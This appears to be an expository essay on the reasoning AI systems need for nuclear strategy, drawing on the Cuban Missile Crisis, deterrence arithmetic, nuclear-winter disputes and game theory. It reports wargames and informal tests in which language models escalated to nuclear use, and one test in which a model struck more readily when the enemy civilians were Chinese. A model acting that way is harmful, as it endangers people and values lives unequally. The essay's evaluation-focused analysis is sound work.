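# What an AI system needs in order to reason about nuclear strategy and international relations

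## The reasoning that a nuclear crisis demands

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states use nuclear weapons, and above all the threat of them, to influence what other states do. It is a branch of international relations with unusually little data. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 and no state has used one in war since, so strategists reason from mathematical models, exercises and a small number of crises. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them.

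In the last few years, researchers and governments have started trying AI systems on the same questions. Most of these systems are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train such a model on a huge body of text until it can answer questions, argue a case and lay out a plan. Judging whether it can reason well about a nuclear crisis requires knowing what reasoning a crisis demands, which is mostly a question about strategy.

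The basic idea in strategy is deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. The Soviet Union had enough troops to take West Berlin throughout the Cold War, and the usual explanation for why it never did is that the United States threatened to fight over the city. Between nuclear powers, deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea provide this capability because they still have their missiles if an attack destroys their home port. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first during a crisis. Bombers parked in rows on open airfields undermine it because whoever attacks first can destroy the other side's bombers on the ground, and both sides know this.

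An escalation ladder is a list of possible actions in a conflict, ordered from concession or protest up to full nuclear war. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice test for language models, reduces the ladder to five: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues do not claim that each rung is worse than the one below, since a conventional attack may well be more dangerous than a nuclear threat.

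How far a government will escalate depends on its resolve, meaning how much loss and risk it will accept rather than give way. A government that would lose a warship rather than lift a blockade has more resolve than one that would lift it at the first shot. Nobody can observe resolve directly, so governments send signals, which are statements or acts meant to change what the other side believes about their intentions. On 24 October 1962, the US Strategic Air Command went to the alert level just short of war, and its commander addressed his forces over an uncoded channel that Soviet listeners could hear.

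### October 1962 as a set of problems

That alert was part of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy tried to get them out without a war. Kennedy and his advisers faced several very different problems at once.

American officials had to count the missiles in Cuba. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction, and analysts worked out from the pictures what the missiles were and how many there might be. A week later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wrote in his notes of a White House meeting that the known missiles were probably no more than 60 per cent of those on the island. General Maxwell Taylor told the same meeting that an air strike could at best destroy 90 per cent of the known ones. Since 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54, even a very successful strike would have left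 about 46 per cent of the missiles. If Cuba held 48, two for each of 24 launchers, about 22 would have survived. American analysts eventually saw 33 missiles, and the Soviet Union shipped 42 home. Physical calculations like this have right answers, given the inputs, and here one multiplication did a good deal to weaken the case for bombing.

American intelligence could not tell from photographs whether the nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. It never located any during the crisis, but a warhead is small and easy to hide, so failing to find one was only weak evidence that there were none. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds and thinks that a search would miss the warheads nine times in ten if they were there. After an empty search, the probability that they are there falls only to 0.45/0.95, or 47 per cent. In fact, well over a hundred were in Cuba, including short-range weapons for use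 against an invasion force, which American officials learned about only decades later.

On the evening of 26 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional private letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a stiffer letter, in which he also demanded that American missiles leave Turkey. Hardliners may have overruled him, or he may have decided that he could get better terms. These explanations recommend different replies, because a concession to Khrushchev would achieve little if he had lost control of his government. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev, argued that he would settle for the promise not to invade, since he could then tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the private letter, while his brother Robert privately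 told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Thompson was reasoning from a model of Khrushchev and his government that no general theory of bargaining would have supplied.

On 27 October, while Washington was still considering Khrushchev's letters, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet officers on the island had acted without Moscow's approval, but officials in Washington could naturally suspect that Moscow had ordered a deliberate escalation. A day later, an American radar station falsely reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida while its operators were running a training tape. Both episodes called for diagnosis, or working out which of several possible causes had produced an alarming event. The U-2 shootdown also called for restraint. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a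 U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy held back the strike.

Predicting the Soviet response to the naval blockade, which took effect on 24 October, was a different kind of problem because it involved interdependent choice, in which neither side can work out its best move without predicting the other's. Khrushchev's orders to his ships depended on what he expected Kennedy to do to a ship that kept going, and Kennedy's readiness to fire depended on how he expected Khrushchev to respond. Most of the ships carrying weapons turned round. American commanders did not know that each of the Soviet submarines they were hunting nearby carried a nuclear torpedo.

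Officials had to make forecasts throughout the crisis, and they often did it badly. In September the American intelligence agencies had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, because doing so would break with its past practice. Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even. War did not come, but that was the more likely outcome whether the chance was one in three or one in a hundred, so it is very little evidence of whether his estimate was accurate.

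On 16 October most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike. Within days he had settled on the blockade, and he said afterwards that a decision in the first 24 hours would probably have been less prudent. Advice should change in response to new arguments and evidence, not because someone reworded or repeated the question. This kind of steadiness was hard to measure among tired men in the Cabinet Room, but it is easy to measure in a language model, which can be asked the same question a thousand times.

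### Four kinds of work for a language model

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same question can produce different recommendations. It is therefore important to distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its tendency, which is what it usually does. A model might give an excellent account of Khrushchev's two letters and then, asked twenty times what Kennedy should do, recommend the air strike in fourteen of its answers. A single good account is decent evidence of capability, but the tendency to recommend the strike shows only when someone repeats the question. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) calls for evaluators to examine the two separately, because a system that can reason well may not do so under the incentives of a real ministry.

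Much of the evidence about tendencies comes from wargames, structured exercises in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, describes a wargame he ran between language models leading rival nuclear powers. Wargames have many uses, including teaching, but League and Dawson focus on analytic wargames in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Designers build these like experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis. League and Dawson add that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and control runs.

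The standard for good performance depends on the task. In research analysis, the model helps a scholar explore possibilities. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence institute RUSI, describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and making it weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Keay then ran scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. Nuclear first use tended to appear when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well short of national collapse. Keay reports that human exercises led him to the same conclusion, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because insights from human exercises went into the simulations. He says that the aim is to map possible paths and that the simulations should not be judged as predictions. Errors matter less in this kind of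 research, since an implausible scenario only wastes some of the researcher's time, and the useful scenarios may be ones that nobody had thought of.

Forecasters estimate probabilities and are judged on calibration. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20 per cent chance should happen. They do not need restraint, or even a good explanation, to forecast well.

A model that plays an opponent has to act as that opponent would. If the real government would threaten nuclear use but the model sends a diplomatic note instead, the human players will learn something false, even if sending the note would be admirable. In *Position*, which argues that AI is not ready for strategic conflicts, Matlin (2026) points out that language models can also write the branches of a scenario, judge the results of ambiguous moves and summarise the lessons afterwards. A model with several of these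 roles shapes both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin would bar any such game from informing plans or policy unless its operators can produce a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that outsiders can audit. In the meantime, Matlin would use open-ended games to look for failures in the models.

Advising a decision-maker is the most demanding of the four jobs. An adviser in October 1962 had to do the arithmetic, read Khrushchev, estimate the odds, show restraint, and give roughly the same advice throughout an evening. A readiness to threaten nuclear use might be accurate in a simulated opponent but alarming in an adviser, so a test result means little until one knows which job it bears on.

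### Government use and human control

Public documents show governments using language models widely, mostly for less dramatic work. The United States has the fullest record. The defence technology site DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025, and that in December it began opening its GenAI.mil platform to more than three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the platform had passed one million users, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), reported over 1.6 million users and moved a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform. Fortune (2026) reports that staff can use special versions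 of ChatGPT and Grok there for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

There are also reports of use closer to the fighting. The Hungarian news site Infostart, in *Atomháborút is kirobbantana a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), repeats press accounts that the Pentagon used Claude in its January 2026 operation in Venezuela. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post article whose headline calls Claude central to the American campaign in Iran. Nuclear systems are a separate matter. Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that existing American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that the current modernisation has made the question of newer AI's role more pressing.

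None of these documents describes a language model advising anyone on nuclear use. As with the warhead problem, this absence is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. Pozniak and Sania argue that governments have strategic reasons to hide their most sensitive uses and suppliers have commercial reasons to do so, which makes the most important deployments the hardest to see.

Governments have been more open about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

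| State | Statement | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the May 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
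| Russia | Report to the 2026 treaty review | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the nuclear field |
| China | Joint affirmation with the US, November 2024 | The need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI | Support for the principle of meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use |

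States word the principle differently, in ways that matter for language models. India and China refer only to the decision. The American and French formulas also cover informing it, which, read literally, includes analysts' work. But a human in the loop for "informing" a president may still be passing on a summary that a model wrote. The Arms Control Association explains that in American usage a person "in the loop" must select and authorise the target, while a person "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. It finds no agreed definitions across states and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had made much the same complaint the previous October.

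Later statements have added little detail. India told a UN meeting in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports no pledge on AI. In early December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press in WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

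### Older models in the tests

The published tests cover older models than the ones people now use. Payne's simulation, from February 2026, pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Not all of these were the strongest versions even then, and Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) raises the question of whether top-tier models would have behaved differently. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, announced on 3 December in Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI and Google had also released successors.

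There appear to be no formal nuclear-policy tests of the newer generation of models yet, only informal ones. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, a blog post from November, Fitoussi (2026) put models in charge of a country that could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. That gap is too large to be chance, but it comes from one scenario in which the target is a missile battery, so it is weak evidence about nuclear choices. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5, and Fitoussi could not reproduce it in Opus 5.5. If models from one developer and one generation can differ this much, older results for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 are an unreliable guide to their successors, which could be better or worse.

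## What physics can settle about nuclear forces

Kennedy's advisers wanted to know how many Cuban missiles would survive an air strike. Strategists ask the same question about every nuclear arsenal, because second-strike capability depends on how many weapons survive. In a hypothetical case, a country keeps 100 missiles in separate underground silos, and an attacker sends two warheads at each silo. Each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, independently of the other. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the defender can expect to keep 4 missiles.

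Published estimates are similar. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Daryl Press estimates that two American warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance today. For 100 silos, that reduces the expected number of survivors from 21 to 4. If the attack on each silo is independent of the others, there is now about a 96 per cent chance that between 1 and 8 silos survive. The chance that none survive is 0.96 to the power of 100, which is under 2 per cent.

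If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a single fault spoils the whole attack, the expected number of surviving missiles rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100, or 13.6. The fault might be a software error shared by all the warheads, or a misjudgment of how much shock the silos can withstand. The average is a bit misleading, because about 4 missiles will survive nine times in ten, and all 100 will survive one time in ten.

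Better warheads do little to offset a shared fault like this. If each warhead's chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected number of survivors falls from 4 to 1 when the fault doesn't occur, but only from 13.6 to 10.9 once the chance of the fault is included. Even perfect warheads would leave that second figure at 10. Halving the chance of the fault, with the original warheads, lowers it to 8.8.

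The chance of a shared fault is also the number the attacker knows least about. Engineers can estimate one missile's reliability by counting failures in test launches, but no country has ever attacked another's silos with hundreds of warheads at once. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a shared fault is below 10 per cent, an attacker would need to carry out 29 full-scale attacks in a row without a shared fault. Component tests and simulations can rule out particular faults, but not the ones nobody has thought of. The 10 per cent is therefore a judgement, and calculating the 0.8 more precisely does not improve it.

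The calculation also assumes that the defender leaves its missiles in their silos. If it launches them on warning, the attacking warheads will hit empty silos. Whether it would do so depends on its government and that government's fear of false alarms. A language model can easily do the arithmetic, so a more informative test is whether it brings up shared faults and early launch when the question mentions neither.

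### Fuel, soot and nuclear winter

The climate effects of nuclear war are also a physical question, and scientists have disagreed about them since the 1980s. Burning cities would give off soot. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the surface. Research groups in the 1980s warned that a war between the superpowers could put enough soot in the stratosphere to ruin harvests around the world, an outcome known as nuclear winter.

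Alan Robock, Owen Toon and colleagues later applied the idea to a much smaller war. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) modelled an attack on subtropical cities with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, which together have less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive yield of the world's arsenal. It found significant cooling and reduced rainfall lasting for years. The result depends on modern cities containing a lot of flammable material, and on smoke rising high enough for the strong subtropical sun to heat it and lift it further. The climate model started with about five million tonnes of soot already in the upper atmosphere.

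In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke to estimate how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. They then simulated the effect on the global climate. Most of the soot in their simulations stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it. The cooling was small and short-lived, and no run produced a nuclear winter. Robock's group objected in a published comment that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburban part of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense city centre.

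Both groups accept that soot in the stratosphere lasts for years. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison of their work, traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. With plenty of fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of smoke upwards. If there is less fuel, the wind may instead push a line of flame across the city.

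*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a third study, from 2020, combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a climate model to simulate a war between India and Pakistan using 100 such weapons. Simulated fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while suburban fires had little or no effect on the climate, according to ZME Science. It therefore seems quite possible that each group is roughly right about the fire it modelled. Much of the remaining dispute is about which kind of fire real targets would produce.

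Congress asked for an independent review, and the result was the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no simulations of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not pick a winner. It did list what nobody knows well enough:

- how much fuel different parts of cities contain, and how much of it would burn
- how rubble burns compared with standing buildings
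- how high the smoke would rise
- how quickly rain would remove the soot

Historical city fires may be a poor guide to how cities would burn today, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Many earlier studies simply assumed a height for the smoke. The committee wants research groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. It suggests modeling wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation.

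Physics can't supply all the inputs, because the amount of soot depends on how many weapons the two sides decide to fire and whether they aim at cities. The National Academies committee notes that some earlier studies assumed countries would use their entire arsenals, when about half is more likely. The dispute also matters for deterrence, because if Robock and Toon are right, a country that attacked enough cities could cause famine at home even if its enemy never fired back. An AI adviser asked about this should explain how the answer depends on fuel and smoke height, and should not treat either group's result as settled.

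### AI in physical modelling

AI systems are already useful for atmospheric physics. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put into daily operation a model trained on decades of past weather. It runs alongside a conventional model, which solves the equations of the atmosphere. The centre reports that the trained model does better on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to produce a forecast.

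A fast model of this kind could help researchers study nuclear winter, which takes many runs with different values for fuel, smoke height and rainfall. But it couldn't learn from past weather records, because they contain no case of burning cities putting millions of tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It would have to learn from conventional simulations, and would reproduce any mistake they shared. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, raises a similar problem with using machine learning to detect missile attacks. There are hardly any real attacks to train on, so developers would have to simulate them.

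Language models have become very good at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when the research organisation Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5.2, one of the models Payne used in his wargame, had already passed 90 per cent in December 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology.

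Scores like these are good evidence that a model can work through a survivability calculation or check the equations in a plume model, but much weaker evidence that it will notice when an input is a guess. A test problem comes with the information needed to solve it, whereas in the silo example someone had to think of the shared fault before anyone could calculate its effect.

### Finding weapons that move and hide

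Silos stay in one place, and satellites can photograph them. Many countries therefore put some of their missiles on trucks or submarines, so that an attacker has to find them first. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that this protection is eroding. (Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons, as opposed to its cities.) In its account, states have kept their weapons safe by hardening them, hiding them and having plenty of them. Accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors have made hiding less effective, and arms reductions have left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy.

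Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, contrasts the present with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Press adds that AI helps pick out hidden and moving targets from the background. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal.

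Commercial satellites illustrate how much more often a place can now be photographed from space. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that two of the early French SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day. Planet now does so six times a day with 21 small satellites, and plans to reach 30 times a day. If those 30 pictures were evenly spaced, they would be 48 minutes apart. A truck driving at an assumed 40 kilometres an hour could be 32 kilometres away by the next picture, compared with 160 kilometres at six pictures a day. This would shrink the area to search by a factor of 25, but 32 kilometres is still a long way, and the truck may have parked in a tunnel.

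Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves. Navies mainly listen for them instead, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that shipping is making the oceans noisier while submarines are getting quieter. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press never gave a valid technical reason for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. This criticism seems fair, though some other countries' submarines may still be vulnerable.

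The Soviet Union's submarines were much less safe than many experts believed. According to Press, the United States sometimes trailed every Soviet submarine at sea during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union often did not know which side was ahead. He warns that a breakthrough can make a country's safest weapons its most vulnerable without any sign of the change. Such a breakthrough is another shared fault, this time on the defender's side. Suppose that a country has four submarines at sea, each with a 10 per cent chance of being under enemy surveillance. If those chances are independent, the chance that the enemy is tracking all four is one in 10,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has secretly learned to track the whole class, the figure rises to about 5 per cent, or 500 times as high. Press recommends a mixture of silos, mobile missiles, aircraft and submarines largely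 because one breakthrough is unlikely to expose them all.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, doubts that better sensors and AI will make such forces easy to find. Lin (2025) sets out the argument in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Some of the data will be wrong, including some that the enemy planted. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what is reliable, and more reports from the same doubtful sources can't supply one. Many different arrangements of forces could also fit the sensor data, and in the worst case the work of sorting through them grows too fast for computing power to keep up.

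Lin points out that the computational argument applies only to the worst case. Ordinary searches may be far easier, and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer quickly. I give this reply less weight than it first seems to deserve, because an attacker who finds nearly all of an enemy's missiles still leaves the enemy some to fire back.

Geist's strongest point is that the defender will respond. The defender knows its own launchers and submarines better than the attacker does, and it can test decoys and jamming against its own sensors before relying on them. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Another review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes the "fog-of-war machines" Geist has in mind, which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception.

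A hypothetical example shows how decoys help the defender. Suppose that 100 launchers are hidden among 900 decoys, and that an AI system flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the decoys. The attacker has 180 suspected launchers, half of them decoys, and has missed 10 real ones. If the defender builds better decoys and the system flags half of them, the attacker has 540 suspected launchers and has still missed 10 real ones.

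Press replies that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise, and that it will improve as it trains on more data about real submarines and launchers. He adds that even sceptics accept that the operators of nuclear forces will feel less sure that those forces are safe. Lieber and Press are probably right that hiding is becoming harder, but this falls well short of showing that an attacker could find everything at once and know that it had. Not all the new technologies favour the attacker. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to make a country's warning and communications harder to destroy.

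Public evidence can't settle the matter, because the best evidence is secret and the contest keeps changing. Horowitz thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability. He expects governments that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. If he is right, a government that wrongly believed its submarines were exposed could do a lot of harm, for example by automating more of its warning and response.

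### How many surviving weapons are enough

If an analyst knew for certain that four missiles would survive an attack, they could use physics to estimate much of the damage those missiles would do, but not to determine whether the prospect of that damage would deter a particular government.

Press describes a long disagreement among experts about how much of a retaliatory threat is needed to deter an attack. Optimists think a threat to a couple of cities is plenty, and that even a small chance of retaliation will stop most leaders. He counts McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser in 1962, among those who thought a vulnerable arsenal could deter. Pessimists answer that deterrence has to work on the most aggressive enemy at the worst moment, when its leader may be enraged or desperate, so they want retaliation to be certain and much larger.

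Nuclear-armed governments have nearly all sided with the pessimists when building their own forces. China was the exception for years. It kept a vulnerable arsenal and maintained that assured retaliation was unnecessary, but it has since begun building a force that could survive an attack. These choices show what governments considered prudent, but nobody knows whether much smaller forces would have deterred their enemies just as well.

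The silo example also leaves open whether a leader would attack. A cautious leader might focus on the one-in-ten chance that all 100 missiles survive. A leader who expected to lose power within the week might decide that a nine-in-ten chance of success was good enough.

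## Choosing when the outcome depends on the other side's choice

A leader who believes that an attack would probably destroy the enemy's missiles still has to ask whether the enemy will launch first. That depends partly on what the enemy believes about the leader, who is also guessing about the enemy. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same problem of interdependent choice over the blockade of Cuba. Predicting how soot or seawater will behave doesn't involve this problem, because their behavior doesn't depend on what anyone expects.

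Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with such choices, and its usual model of a nuclear crisis is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. In the version below, a driver gets 1 for winning, 0 for swerving and −100 for a crash. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
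| A keeps going | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

A should keep going if B will swerve, and swerve if B will keep going. The game therefore has two obvious equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither driver gains by switching alone. A wins in one and B wins in the other. In a third equilibrium, each driver keeps going with probability 1/101, and they crash about once in 10,000 games. The mathematics does not determine which of these to expect. If each driver believes the other will swerve, both can reason correctly from that belief, keep going, and die.

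Players need something besides the payoffs to coordinate their expectations. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to apply game theory to nuclear strategy, thought that people often settle on whatever stands out to both of them. In the Korean War, the Yalu River was an obvious place to stop because it marked the Chinese border, and American commanders mostly kept their bombers on the Korean side.

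A driver can also try to win through commitment, by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises Schelling's argument that a credible threat depends partly on a government's ability to limit its own future options. But few people would believe a government that claimed to have committed itself to a full nuclear war over Cuba. With the payoffs above, keeping going is worthwhile only if a driver is more than 99 per cent sure that the other will swerve.

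### Raising the risk a little at a time

Schelling's way around this problem, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening to start a nuclear war, a government can take a step that makes war slightly more likely to start through an accident, a misreading or a disobedient officer, and leave the other side to decide whether to put up with the extra danger. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where nobody knows exactly when they will slip. Strategists call the deliberate use of this danger brinkmanship. It is dangerous because of events like the downing of a U-2 over Cuba, which a Soviet crew carried out without Moscow's approval.

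The payoffs from Chicken are enough to work out how much danger is worth accepting. Suppose that a government can yield now, which is worth 0, or stand firm for one more round and yield afterwards if the other side holds. Let p be the chance that the round ends in disaster, and q the chance that the other side yields if it doesn't. Standing firm is then worth

−100p + (1 − p)q

and it beats yielding only if 100p is less than (1 − p)q. With q at 0.3, the highest tolerable p is about 0.3 per cent. With q at 0.6, it is about 0.6 per cent. A government that overestimates the other side's willingness to yield by a factor of two will accept twice the risk of disaster that it should.

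For example, take a round with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster. A government that puts q at 0.6 expects a gain of about 0.1, but if q is really 0.3, it should expect a loss of about 0.2. The value of −100 for nuclear war is a guess, and many people would say that nuclear war is far more than a hundred times as bad as winning a crisis is good. At −10,000, the tolerable risk falls to about 0.003 per cent if q is 0.3 and 0.006 per cent if q is 0.6, but the second is still twice the first.

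The value of q also changes as the crisis goes on. Suppose the other government is equally likely to be stubborn or soft. A stubborn government never yields, and a soft one has a 60 per cent chance of yielding each round. At the start q is 0.3. If the government does not yield in the first round, the chance that it is soft drops to 29 per cent and q drops to 0.17. If it does not yield in the second round either, q drops to 0.08. The tolerable risk has then fallen from 0.3 per cent to 0.08 per cent, while both sides have probably put more forces on alert and raised the actual risk.

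Holding out can work because the other government draws the same inference from this government's refusal to yield. A language model can solve the inequality instantly, but estimating q is harder because q depends on what the other government believes about this one.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Brinkmanship explains how a crisis can slide into a war that nobody wanted. The political scientist James Fearon asked why governments ever choose war when it destroys things both sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he argued that some bargain is nearly always better for both sides than war, so explaining a war requires identifying what stopped them from reaching such a bargain.

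Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. A therefore expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

One obstacle is private information. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85 per cent, it expects 75 from war, but B, still thinking the figure is 60, will offer at most 70. A could say it is stronger than it looks, but a weaker A would say the same to get a better deal. A could demonstrate the weapon, but then B might find a way to counter it. Resolve is also private, and governments have an incentive to exaggerate it.

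The other main obstacle is commitment. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will fall to 30 per cent within ten years. B can offer A 60 today and sincerely promise never to ask for more, but no court will enforce the promise, and in ten years B could push A down to 20. A may prefer to fight while it is still strong. Honest talk can't solve this, because the two sides already agree on all the facts. Fearon's distinction is useful for judging advice from an AI system, because better communication is a reasonable remedy for the first obstacle but not for a commitment problem, and a system that recommends it for every crisis has missed the difference.

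### Learning by self-play

Computers have become extremely good at some kinds of interdependent choice, mostly through self-play, in which a system improves by playing a game many times against copies of itself. It starts with poor or random moves. After each game, the training procedure makes the moves that led to wins more likely and the others less likely. The improved system then plays against copies of itself, and the process repeats, so its opponent improves at the same pace.

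During 40 days of self-play, the Go program AlphaGo Zero found the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. David Silver, who led the work on its predecessor, AlphaGo, at Google DeepMind, describes these results in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

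Poker is closer to a crisis because players hide their cards and bluff. Poker programs commonly use regret minimisation, which is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program plays rock against paper and scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the program records a regret of 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round it plays scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third, and it keeps adding up regrets after every round. Over many rounds its average play approaches one third for each move, which no opponent can beat in the long run. Poker programs make the same calculation at every decision point.

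In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, partly by making bets that they associated with bad players. Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown, one of its developers, who says that it sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Professionals now make such bets more often, because the bets work if the player mixes strong hands and bluffs in the right proportions.

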